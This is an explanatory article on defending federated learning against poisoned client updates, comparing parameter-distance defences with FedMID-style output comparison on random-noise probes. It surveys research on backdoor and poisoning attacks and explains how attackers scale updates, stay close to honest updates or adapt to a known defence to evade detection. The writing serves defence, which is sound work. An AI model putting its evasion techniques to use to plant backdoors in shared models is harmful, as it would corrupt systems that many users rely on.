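# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning by comparing model outputs on synthetic inputs

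## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the server's problem

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model locally on its own data, such as photographs, typed messages or patient records, and sends only the trained parameters to a central server. These parameters are the numbers that determine what the model computes. The server merges the copies into one model. Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, and a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies has applied it to drug discovery.

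In federated learning, the server never sees participants' training data, so it cannot see how a participant produced the model it sent. A participant may send a deliberately harmful model. Several recent defences look for such participants by running every submitted model on the same synthetic inputs and comparing what the models compute.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The participants are called clients, and training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, whose parameters form a long vector φᵗ. Client *i* starts from these parameters and trains on its private dataset Dᵢ, often passing over the data several times, until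 it has a local model θᵢᵗ. It then reports its local update, the difference Δᵢᵗ = θᵢᵗ − φᵗ. The server averages the updates, weights each by the number of training examples behind it, and adds the result to the old global model:

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t + \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,\Delta_i^t}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

The sums run over the clients that took part in the round. A client with 1,500 photographs counts three times as much as a client with 500. Even if clients send only updates instead of whole models, the server can recover a complete working network for each client, because it has φᵗ and can add the update to it.

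Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a useful model, which is a little surprising. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this shared starting point, which it gives to all clients in every round.

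### What a malicious client can do

A plain average offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any fixed weighted sum of updates equal any vector it chooses. For example, if the server takes the unweighted average of *n* updates and the attacker, client *n*, wants the result to be U, it sends nU minus the sum of the other updates. The other updates then cancel out, and the average is U.

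That trick requires knowledge of the other updates, but a cruder attack does not. The attacker trains a harmful model and multiplies its update by a large factor so that averaging no longer dilutes it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that one attacker, selected in one round, could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's own task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, an attacker could reach 50% accuracy by controlling 8 of them, whereas one who only tampered with training data needed to control 400.

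Sending a deliberately harmful model is called poisoning. Some attackers corrupt the client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and then train as usual. Others change the training procedure or edit the parameters directly. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) observe in *FLTrust* that training on poisoned data yields a poisoned update, so the server can mostly ignore the distinction. In either case, the attacker fully controls the client's data, its learning rate and the weights it submits, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot control the server or the honest clients.

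An untargeted attack lowers the global model's overall accuracy or prevents training from converging. A targeted attack adds a behaviour the attacker has chosen and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The usual targeted attack is a backdoor, where the chosen behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In much of the literature, the trigger is a small pattern of pixels added to an image, but it can also be a feature of the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. An attacker with this kind of backdoor does not need to alter the image when the model is in use.

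Researchers therefore report two numbers. Test accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Test accuracy is enough to measure an untargeted attack. Backdoors require both numbers, because a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy, and because a defence could lower the attack success rate by making the model much less accurate overall. Even an unpoisoned model rarely has an attack success rate of exactly zero, since ordinary mistakes put some inputs in the attacker's class.

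### How much the attacker knows

A defence that stops a naive attacker may be useless against an informed one. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, grade attackers by whether their knowledge is null, partial or complete. For output comparison the more useful grading is that of Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FedMID*, who test their defence against attackers at three levels:

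- A *non-omniscient* attacker knows nothing about the honest clients. It has its own data and the global model that the server sends to everyone, and it typically flips labels and trains.
- An *omniscient* attacker has some statistics of the honest updates, such as their average and standard deviation. (The name promises rather more than that.) It uses them to calibrate the poisoned update so that it does not stand out.
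- An *adaptive* attacker knows which defence the server runs and trains the poisoned model to get past it.

Adaptive attackers matter most when judging a defence, because a server should not count on keeping its method secret. They are also the hardest to test against, because each defence calls for its own attack and a researcher may not think of the best one.

It is unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran well-known poisoning attacks under more practical conditions and found that several were unstable, or worked only by visibly reducing ordinary accuracy. They object in particular to the assumption that attackers can see the honest updates, because such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update, and would then risk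 missing the deadline. They also object to the common assumption that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, given what it costs to break into that many devices. They want researchers to report how steady an attack is over time and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy, because success in the final round alone can mislead.

Poisoning attacks may be harder than the literature suggests, but most systems would not stop one that worked. Of the fourteen federated learning platforms they surveyed, eleven came with no defence against poisoning.

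### Honest clients that disagree

Malicious clients are hard to find because honest clients also send different updates, since their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source, and federated data are usually non-IID. One person's phone might hold mostly photographs of a dog, while another's holds receipts. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) note in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that hospitals in the Southern Hemisphere may see more skin cancer than those in the North, so the mix of diagnoses varies by region. Clients' inputs can also vary, as when people write the same word in different handwriting, and some clients have more data than others.

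During training, each client pulls the model towards what suits its own data. Li and colleagues describe this as drift, in which a local model moves towards a local optimum that may be far from the global one, and can move further with more local training. An honest client with unusual data therefore sends an unusual update, which the server has to distinguish from an attacker's.

Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, so researchers split a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. They usually do this with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. In the *FedMID* experiments, a draw for each image class sets the share of that class each client receives. A smaller value of the distribution's single parameter, β, makes the shares more uneven. Han and colleagues use 0.5 by default.

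Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used a close variant that draws a mix of classes for each client, and they call the parameter α. When α is very large, every client has the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client ends up with images of only one class. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Even with no attacker, the accuracy of FedAvg fell to around 35% as the split became more uneven, in one setting where five clients took part per round. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 86%.

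### Judging clients by their parameters

Most early defences treat each local update as a vector and look for outliers. Three of them are often used as baselines.

The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replaces the average in the update formula. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one. The server therefore ignores extreme values without evaluating any client as a whole.

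Krum, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, compares clients' whole updates. With *n* clients, of which at most *f* are malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared Euclidean distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest score. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, for example, it counts the 14 nearest. The score must leave out the distant updates. If it covered all of them, some attackers could send far-off vectors to shift the centre of the group, and another could place its update at the new centre and be selected. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates.

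FLTrust compares each client's update with a reference update that the server computes itself. The server collects a small clean dataset, around 100 examples, and trains on it in each round to get the reference. Each client's weight in the average is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. Before averaging, the server rescales all updates to the length of the reference so that no client can gain influence by sending a very large one.

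The median and Krum both need a majority of honest clients. If attackers submit fewer than half the values for a parameter, the median always lies between two honest values, but at half or more it may not. Bareilles and colleagues give a general version of this limit for rules that use only the submitted vectors. They measure a rule's worst-case squared distance from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. With n clients, f of them attackers, no rule can keep this ratio bounded unless n − 2f > 0, and even then it cannot be below f/(n − 2f). With 20 clients, this lower bound is one third for 4 attackers and 4.5 for 9. Because the error is relative to the honest spread, non-IID data, which widen that spread, also weaken the guarantee in absolute terms.

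*FedMID* and most other methods that compare outputs across clients also assume an honest majority. This assumption must hold among the clients drawn for each round, which is stricter than requiring it among all clients. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, at least half of those drawn will be malicious in about one round in forty.

FLTrust does not have this requirement because its reference does not come from the clients. Cao and colleagues used it to train a digit recogniser with 60% of clients malicious, colluding and aware of the defence. The recogniser's error rate was 4%, the same as FedAvg's with no attack. But FLTrust needs a clean dataset that does not differ too much from the clients' data.

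### A server with nothing to test on

The server has every client's model and could run each one to see what it does, but it needs input data to do so. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the server cannot evaluate the models directly because the clients own all the data, and that assuming the server has its own test data is a strong assumption and often impractical.

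*FLTrust* has the server's operator collect a small clean dataset. Google can ask employees to type on its keyboard, and a company that needs digits can pay people to label a hundred of them. This is much less convincing for hospital scans or bank records, and Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic to expect the server to hold data that reflect the clients' own. A clean test set would also expose only some attacks. It would reveal a model that an untargeted attacker had ruined, but it would miss a backdoored model, which gets ordinary inputs right, because the server does not know the trigger.

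The server can instead make up its own inputs, here called probe inputs, feed the same ones to every client's model and compare the results. A probe input doesn't need a correct output, as long as honest models respond to it in similar ways and poisoned models respond differently. In *FedMID* the inputs are random noise, and the server compares the values that the networks compute in their inner layers. Dou and colleagues instead have the server build a synthetic labelled dataset from the sequence of global models, and look for clients whose models have unusual losses on it. Neither method requires clients to share their private data. It is unclear whether a network's response to noise has much to do with how it treats photographs, and even less clear whether a backdoor would be detectable when no input contains the trigger.

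## Why distances between parameters can mislead

A server that compares clients by parameter distance may raise a false alarm, because models with very different parameters can compute the same function. It may also miss an attack, because models with nearly equal parameters can compute different functions. Both errors can occur in a network with only six weights.

### Three small networks

The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

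$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here *x* is a row of two numbers, each column of W₁ holds the weights going into one hidden unit, and W₂ holds the two weights going out. The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Suppose three clients send these parameters:

$$A:\ W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\ W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B:\ W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\ W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\qquad C:\ W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\ W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

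A's first hidden unit computes relu(x₁), its second computes relu(3x₂), and the output is twice the first plus the second. B is A with the two hidden units and their output weights swapped, so A and B give the same output on every input. C is A with the second output weight changed from 1 to −1.

| Pair | Parameter distance | Difference in output at x = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | √22 ≈ 4.7 | 0 |
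| A and C | 2 | 6 |
| B and C | √30 ≈ 5.5 | 6 |

A server that rejects the client whose parameters are farthest from the others would reject B, even though B computes the same function as A, and keep C. On the input (1, 1), A and B both output 5 while C outputs −1, so comparing outputs on this single input shows that C differs.

Output comparison can also fail on these three networks if the server does it carelessly. On the input (1, −1), one hidden unit in each network is off and all three networks give 2, so a server that used only this probe would miss C. Hidden outputs also depend on the order of the units. On (1, 1) they are (1, 3) for A and (3, 1) for B, so a server that compared them position by position would raise the same false alarm as before.

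### Different parameters, same function

B is A with its hidden units reordered. To reorder the units of any such network, multiply W₁ on the right by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiply W₂ on the left by its transpose:

$$\mathrm{relu}(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2 = \mathrm{relu}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

This works because relu acts on each unit separately, so the reordering can come before or after it, and because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, give the general rule for deeper networks. Each hidden layer can have its own permutation, provided the next layer's weights undo it, and only the inputs and final outputs must stay in order. In convolutional networks, the permutations reorder whole channels instead of single units.

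The units in a hidden layer of L units can be ordered in L! ways (*Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, 2020). *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of equivalent arrangements at nearly 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units.

The weights of a relu network can also be rescaled without changing its function. For any positive *c*, relu(cz) equals c·relu(z), so multiplying the weights into a unit by *c* can be offset by dividing the weights out of it by *c*. With *c* = 100, the weight into A's first unit goes from 1 to 100 and the weight out of it from 2 to 0.02. This moves the parameters by about 99, almost fifty times the distance between A and C. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer to a standard mean and variance, likewise cancels any change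 in the overall size of the weights that feed it.

Clients that fine-tune a large pretrained model often train only low-rank adapters. The client freezes a large weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product UV of two thin matrices. Doubling U and halving V leaves the product unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both, so two clients can learn the same correction but send very different factors. This can distort averages as well as distances. If one client sends U = V = 1 and another sends U = V = −1, both have learned the correction 1, but their factors average to zero, and the product of those averages is also zero. For distances, the server can avoid the problem by multiplying each client's factors together before comparing clients, which doesn't require running any model.

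### Similar parameters, different function

Missed attacks are the more serious error because an attacker can cause them on purpose. The attacker can keep each parameter within the natural variation of honest updates while pushing many of them in a harmful direction. No single parameter looks extreme, so a coordinate-wise median has no obvious outliers to exclude.

Distances between whole updates may not expose an attacker either. If honest updates scatter independently around their average, they are about √2 times as far from one another as from the average. An attacker can therefore move an update some way from the average in a harmful direction and still keep it closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *FLARE* that such a model can still misclassify the inputs the attacker has chosen. Han and colleagues observe, however, that having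 to stay close keeps an untargeted attack from doing much damage.

Models with similar parameters can also produce different outputs when there is no attack. Zhou, Zhang and Tsang (2023), in *Mode Connectivity and Data Heterogeneity of Federated Learning*, trained several global models on CIFAR-10 from the same initial parameters, varying how unevenly the data was split among the clients. The trained models were closer to one another than to their starting point, yet they gave different labels to more than 20% of the inputs.

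### Layers on different scales

Han and colleagues call the mismatch between parameters and function "functional inconsistency". They also describe "structural inconsistency", which arises because a network's layers differ in type and scale. When a defence joins all the parameters into one vector, a difference in one layer can mask a difference in another.

Suppose two clients' models differ by 0.01 in each of the million weights of an inner layer, and by 0.05 in each of the 5,000 weights of the final layer. The inner layer adds 100 to the squared Euclidean distance between the models, and the final layer adds 12.5. The distance is therefore about 10.6, compared with 10 if the final layers were identical. The final layer turns hidden outputs into class scores and its weights differ five times as much, but it hardly affects the distance.

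### The experiments behind FedMID

Before presenting their defence, Han and colleagues report three experiments meant to show that these problems arise in federated learning. The experiments use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier.

In one experiment, five clients trained the network on the same CIFAR-10 data from the same initial weights, and only the order of the training examples differed. The distance between their updates grew with each pass over the data. To compare what the models computed, Han and colleagues fed CIFAR-10 test images to each model, made a table of the distances between the images' hidden outputs, and compared the tables across models. Reordering a layer's units does not change the distance between two images, so this comparison avoids the false alarm that B would cause. The tables stayed about as similar as after the first pass, and sometimes became more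 similar.

This shows that two models' parameters can move apart while the functions they compute stay similar. Permutation may not be the reason, since parameters can also drift apart in directions that barely affect the outputs. Han and colleagues plot distances relative to those after the first epoch, which shows that the distances grew but not whether they were large enough to make an honest client look malicious.

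In a second experiment, two of ten clients were attackers that flipped labels. After each round, Han and colleagues divided the distance among honest clients by the distance between honest and malicious ones. A low ratio means that the honest clients form a tight group with the attackers well outside it. In the six-weight example, with A and B honest, the ratio is about 1.25 for parameters and 0 for outputs. With ResNet-18, the ratio was far smaller for hidden outputs than for parameters, and the parameter ratio rose during training.

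This is the best evidence of the three, because it measures the separation that a defence needs. But a backdoored model's hidden outputs may be much harder to tell apart from an honest model's, because a backdoor, unlike label-flipping, does not change what the model does on ordinary images.

To measure structural inconsistency, Han and colleagues trained a model with FedAvg among 20 clients with non-IID data and, after 100 rounds, measured how much the clients' updates varied in each part of the network. The updates varied considerably more in the early blocks than in the last ones. A defence that treats all parameters alike would therefore give each early weight more influence, on average, than each late one. The early blocks may still not dominate the total distance, because the last group of blocks in a ResNet-18 holds about three quarters of the parameters and the first group less than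 2%.

A server can also easily fix structural inconsistency without looking at outputs, by computing a separate parameter distance for each layer, putting the distances on a common scale and combining them. FedMID already normalises its own scores layer by layer. Although the experiment is a good argument against joining all parameters into one vector, it is only weak evidence against using parameters at all.

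### Do honest clients swap hidden units?

The false alarm in the example depends on B's units being in a different order from A's. Han and colleagues say that permutations can arise during federated training and cite two earlier works. One of them, *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), states that a hidden unit in one client's network is unlikely to correspond to the unit with the same number in another's. One would expect this of networks trained from separate random starts, but clients in FedAvg all start each round from the same parameters, and in the *FedMID* experiments they then train for a single epoch.

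Research on linear mode connectivity gives a way to test this. Two models are linearly connected if every weighted average of their parameters performs about as well as they do. If performance drops for some of these averages, there is a barrier between the models. Permutation can cause a barrier because averaging then mixes units that compute different things. For example, the average of A and B gives 6 at (1, 1), although both networks give 5.

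The effect is large for networks that start separately. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random parameters. Along the straight line between the two trained networks' parameters, the error rate rose by up to around 70 percentage points. After they reordered one network's units to match the other's, it rose by only 3 to 8 points. The mismatch in unit order probably also explains why FedAvg needs a shared starting point.

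FedAvg is closer to an experiment in which researchers copy a partly trained network and finish training each copy with the data in a different order. Sharma and colleagues report that the copies stay linearly connected if they split after a short early phase. This phase is about 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on the much bigger ImageNet dataset. Copies that split earlier have a barrier between them. In Han and colleagues' first experiment, the clients split at the beginning and were never averaged, so it is weak evidence about clients that branch off in round 50 and are averaged an epoch later.

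The copies in these experiments were trained on the same data, unlike clients in federated learning. Zhou and colleagues tested ten clients with non-IID data over 200 rounds, with one local epoch per round. Different data pushed the local models in different directions, but they stayed close to the global model, and each was linearly connected to it in every case tested. This held even with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which splits the data very unevenly.

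Two networks can be linearly connected even if their units do not line up. Ito and colleagues describe independently trained networks that were connected without any reordering of units once the researchers corrected the scale of the outputs. These networks were extremely wide, with, for instance, 8,192 units in each hidden layer. At ordinary widths, the absence of a barrier between two networks is reasonable evidence against large permutations.

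Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, tried to estimate how many units are displaced, noting that earlier work had asserted misalignment between clients without demonstrating it. They trained on almost evenly split data and deliberately shuffled some hidden units during local training, until accuracy fell to the level they had seen with very uneven data. On CIFAR-10, they had to shuffle about 3.8% of the units on each client. The true share of displaced units may well be lower, because the method attributes all the harm from uneven data to displacement, when ordinary drift surely causes some of it.

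Another of their tests seems to contradict this. They fed 500 test images to the global model and to a client's model after 20 local epochs, then paired the units whose responses were most alike. In one layer, only about 6% of the units were paired with the unit in the same position. But Li and colleagues warn that this figure does not measure the actual permutation, because units that respond alike, or hardly respond at all, can be paired with a unit in a different position even if they haven't moved. They also modified the networks to tie each unit to its position, which raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The gain would probably have been larger if permutations were frequent and large.

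Honest clients in an ordinary FedAvg round are therefore unlikely to resemble B. Permutation could matter during the first few rounds, or if clients train for a long time between rounds or start from different parameters. Large rescalings also seem unlikely after one epoch from a shared start, though none of these experiments measured rescaling. Better reasons to distrust parameter distance are that honest clients with unusual data drift apart even without permutation or rescaling, and that attackers can deliberately stay close.

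A server that suspects permutation could try to undo it before measuring distances. Weight matching searches for the reordering that brings two models' parameters closest together, and the version in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) runs in seconds. However, it works best on fully trained networks. Sharma and colleagues found that it failed before about 80 epochs of training, and Ito and colleagues report that it works poorly when the models have learned from different data. In the middle of federated training, clients' models are only partly trained and have learned from different data.

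### What parameter methods still offer

Parameter methods are practical because the server already has the parameters, so it does not have to create probe inputs or run every client's model on them. The coordinate-wise median and Krum can also be applied to any architecture, small or large, without any information about what the parameters do.

Wang and colleagues, who favour comparing hidden outputs, acknowledge that some parameter methods also come with proofs that the server's result stays near the honest average. Such a proof covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including ones not yet invented. It does not rule out a backdoor, because a small error in the average may be all an attacker needs. The support for FedMID is experimental, and in its own benchmarks the parameter method FedCPA sometimes does as well or slightly better.

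Researchers are still developing parameter-based methods, and recent ones use much more than a single distance. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026) introduced FedMAST, which computes 22 features of each client's update, including its size and direction, how the change is distributed among the layers, and the shape of the changes within particular layers. For each feature, the server measures how far a client is from the round's median, relative to the typical spread.

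FedMAST then makes three main checks, looking for clients with extreme features in the current round, clients that deviate from previously accepted updates, and odd combinations of features. The last check is aimed at attackers who know the defence and might keep their whole update close to the historical norm by concentrating the change in the late layers. FedMAST therefore scores overall distance and late-layer size together. It normally rejects a client that fails two of the three checks. It also keeps a separate score for each client that adds up small shifts in the same direction over many rounds, because these can be invisible in any one round.

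Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, drawing ten per round. Against six backdoor attacks, the average attack success rate over the last 100 rounds was between 0.9% and 2.6%, while the competing defences they chose for each attack all left it above 85%. An attack they designed to evade FedMAST succeeded less than 1% of the time. FedMAST increased the running time by 9.1%.

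The results also show that an attacker can easily evade a single parameter signal. One attack keeps its updates aligned with honest ones layer by layer. The score that tracks clients over time caught 89% of these updates, while each of the other signals caught less than 2%. When Subramanian and colleagues removed that score, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to 24%.

In the main tests, FedMAST started with a record of 50 earlier rounds without any attack. In one test without this record, the attack succeeded on about 20% of triggered images in the first two rounds, after which FedMAST rejected every malicious update. The defence also needs stable client identifiers to follow clients over time, and Subramanian and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who return under new identities. They also did not compare it with FedMID or any other method that compares outputs, so their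 results do not show which approach is better.

FedMAST's biggest drawback is that it rejects many honest updates, between 4% and 24% in the six main experiments and up to 29% in further tests with more uneven data. It repeatedly rejected the same clients. In the main experiments, five of the data partitions accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, and FedMAST rejected their updates 69% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly fell, but the global model learned little from those clients. In one of the tests with more uneven data, the clients FedMAST rejected most often did not have an especially unusual mix of classes.

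## How random noise can stand in for client data

The server can draw probe inputs at random because it doesn't need to know the correct outputs for them. Networks A and C from the previous section give different outputs whenever the second number in the input is positive. If the server draws both numbers from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered at 0, the networks differ on half of all inputs. With ten random inputs, the server would miss the difference only about once in a thousand tries.

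FedMID applies the same idea to images. The server draws every pixel value independently from the standard normal distribution, so the pictures look like television static.

### What a meaningless input can reveal

Noise will practically never activate a backdoor. The trigger in the *FedMID* experiments is a 5 × 5 pixel patch, or 75 numbers in a colour image. Even if a probe only had to match the sign of each number, the chance of a match would be one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Noise can therefore expose a backdoor only if planting it also changed the model's outputs on inputs without the trigger.

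*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes one such side effect. In its example, an attacker wants a phone keyboard to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria tastes". Training on this sentence raises the score of "delicious" after those words, but also raises it slightly after almost any other words.

The bias of the output layer is one reason for this. The bias is a number that the network adds to a class's score whatever the input. In standard classification training with learning rate η, a single example changes the bias of class *c* by

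$$\Delta b_c = \begin{cases}\eta\,(1-p_c) & \text{if the example's label is } c\\ -\eta\,p_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where p_c is the probability that the model gave to *c*. The bias therefore tends to rise as long as *c* is more common among the client's labels than in the model's predictions. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds of "delicious" by about 2.7 on every input, including nonsense.

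The shift in a model's predictions is largest when the attacker's data concentrate on a few labels. If the backdoor sentence makes up half of the attacker's training data, a handful of words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make up half the labels. DeepSight looks for such shifts by comparing each client's predictions with the global model's on 20,000 random inputs. The predictions don't need to make sense for this comparison.

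However, an honest client whose photographs are mostly of dogs will also raise the score of "dog" on noise. The shift shows which labels were common in the training data, not whether the client is malicious, and Rieger and colleagues use it to group clients with similar data. An attacker can also reduce the shift by training on fewer poisoned examples, but this weakens the backdoor.

Hidden layers respond to noise as well. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, feed 100 noise inputs to every client's model and average the hidden outputs. They justify this with a first-order approximation. Let *a*(θ) be the average hidden outputs of a model with parameters θ, and let the matrix J hold their derivatives with respect to the parameters, taken at the global model φ. For a small local update Δᵢ,

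$$\|a(\theta_i)-a(\phi)\|^2 \approx \Delta_i^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta_i$$

The ordinary squared parameter distance, ΔᵢᵀΔᵢ, counts every parameter equally. The matrix JᵀJ instead weights parameter changes by their effect on the hidden outputs. But J describes only the outputs on noise, so a change that affects only the outputs on photographs would get no weight.

Some evidence suggests that a network's responses to noise and to real data overlap. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a small "teacher" network to recognise handwritten digits. The network also had extra outputs that this training did not use. A "student" network started from the same initial parameters and learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on Gaussian noise. It then classified 75% of real digits correctly without training on a digit or a label. A student that started from different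 parameters classified 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

Noise even worked better than real digits as the student's training input. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of noise, which activates more of the network's internal directions than images that resemble one another do.

Output comparison can meet the need for a common starting point because FedAvg gives all clients the same one in every round. The result may still not carry over, since this network had only one hidden layer and a student can accumulate a faint signal over many training steps, while the server takes only one set of measurements.

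### Why noise upsets hidden layers

In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose a filter in the first layer subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, pixel values have a standard deviation of 1, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95. The filter's output then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on photographs. On noise, where neighbours are unrelated, it is 1.41, more than four times as large. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels gives much smaller outputs on noise than on photographs. Later layers receive these unusual values and can distort them further.

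Noise with the same mean and variance as real images still lacks their structure, so it may produce very different statistics inside the network, as Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Knowledge Within*. They warn that this mismatch is especially harmful in networks with batch normalisation.

A batch normalisation layer handles each channel separately, in two steps:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad \hat z = \gamma\,\tilde z+\beta$$

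A batch normalisation layer standardises its input *z* using a mean μ and variance σ², then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of both. In normal use after training, it uses these averages instead, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

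The stored statistics describe the client's data, so they can be badly wrong for noise. For example, a channel might have a stored mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.2, while noise gives it values with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. After standardising, real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like the data the next layer was trained on. The noise values have mean (3 − 0.5)/0.2 = 12.5 and standard deviation 2/0.2 = 10. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, γ is 1 and β is 0, the average output after a ReLU is about 13 for noise and 0.4 for real data.

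Noise can also leave a channel inactive. If the noise produced values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 in the same channel, normalizing them with the stored statistics would give a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the ReLU would output zero for practically every probe. The server can't use a channel to tell an honest model from a poisoned one when both output zero there.

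### Normalising with the batch's own statistics

FedMID's remedy is to standardise the noise with its own mean and variance. The procedure has five steps:

1. The server draws one batch of noise images, which it uses for every client.
2. It rebuilds each client's model and switches the batch normalisation layers to training mode, so that they use the current batch's statistics. It does not train the model.
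3. At the first of these layers, the model computes each channel's mean and variance over the noise batch and standardises the channel with them.
4. The layer applies the client's own γ and β and passes the values on. Each later batch normalisation layer does the same with the values that reach it.
5. The server records the hidden outputs.

In the example channel, the noise has a batch mean of 3 and a batch standard deviation of 2, so standardising it gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as with real data. The layer then applies its learned γ and β to values on the scale they were trained for. Each batch normalisation layer repeats this correction, which prevents the distortion from building up through the network.

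In most software, training mode also updates the stored statistics, so the server should run the probes on a copy of each model. Otherwise, the noise will alter the statistics that the server later combines.

### The evidence from knowledge distillation

Han and colleagues took the switch from research on knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Distillation normally uses the teacher's training data, which may be private. Researchers had tried Gaussian noise instead, but the students were only 10% to 15% accurate on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing.

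Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, traced the failure to the stored statistics. When they fed noise to a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, most channels in a late layer had average outputs close to zero. With the batch's own statistics, the distribution of these averages looked similar to the one for real photographs. They then trained students on noise with the teacher in each mode, and on real data for comparison:

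| Dataset | Student | Noise, stored statistics | Noise, batch statistics | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | MobileNetV2 | 45.0% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-16-8 | 1.2% | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Food101 | ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 54.2% | 67.6% |

These accuracies, measured on real test images, are impressive because the students did not start from the teacher's parameters and most had a different architecture. A trained network's responses to noise evidently contain most of what another network needs to classify photographs. Switching the teacher to batch statistics also did no harm on real data, where a CIFAR-10 student reached 92.8%.

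The noise-trained student's accuracy was close to chance unless it used batch statistics on the test images too, or first adjusted its stored statistics on real data. The method also needs large batches to estimate the statistics well, and Raikwar and Mishra used 256 images at a time.

The results give indirect support for using noise to detect untargeted attacks. They show that a network's responses to noise reflect its ordinary behaviour, which such attacks damage. The results may not extend to backdoors, because a student could match its teacher on nearly all photographs without picking up a backdoor, and Raikwar and Mishra did not test whether backdoors transfer.

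### What the switch leaves out

Standardising guarantees only that the noise and the real data have the same mean and variance in each channel. Their distributions can still be very different, so this is not enough to establish Han and colleagues' claim that both have the same, approximately standard normal distribution after standardising.

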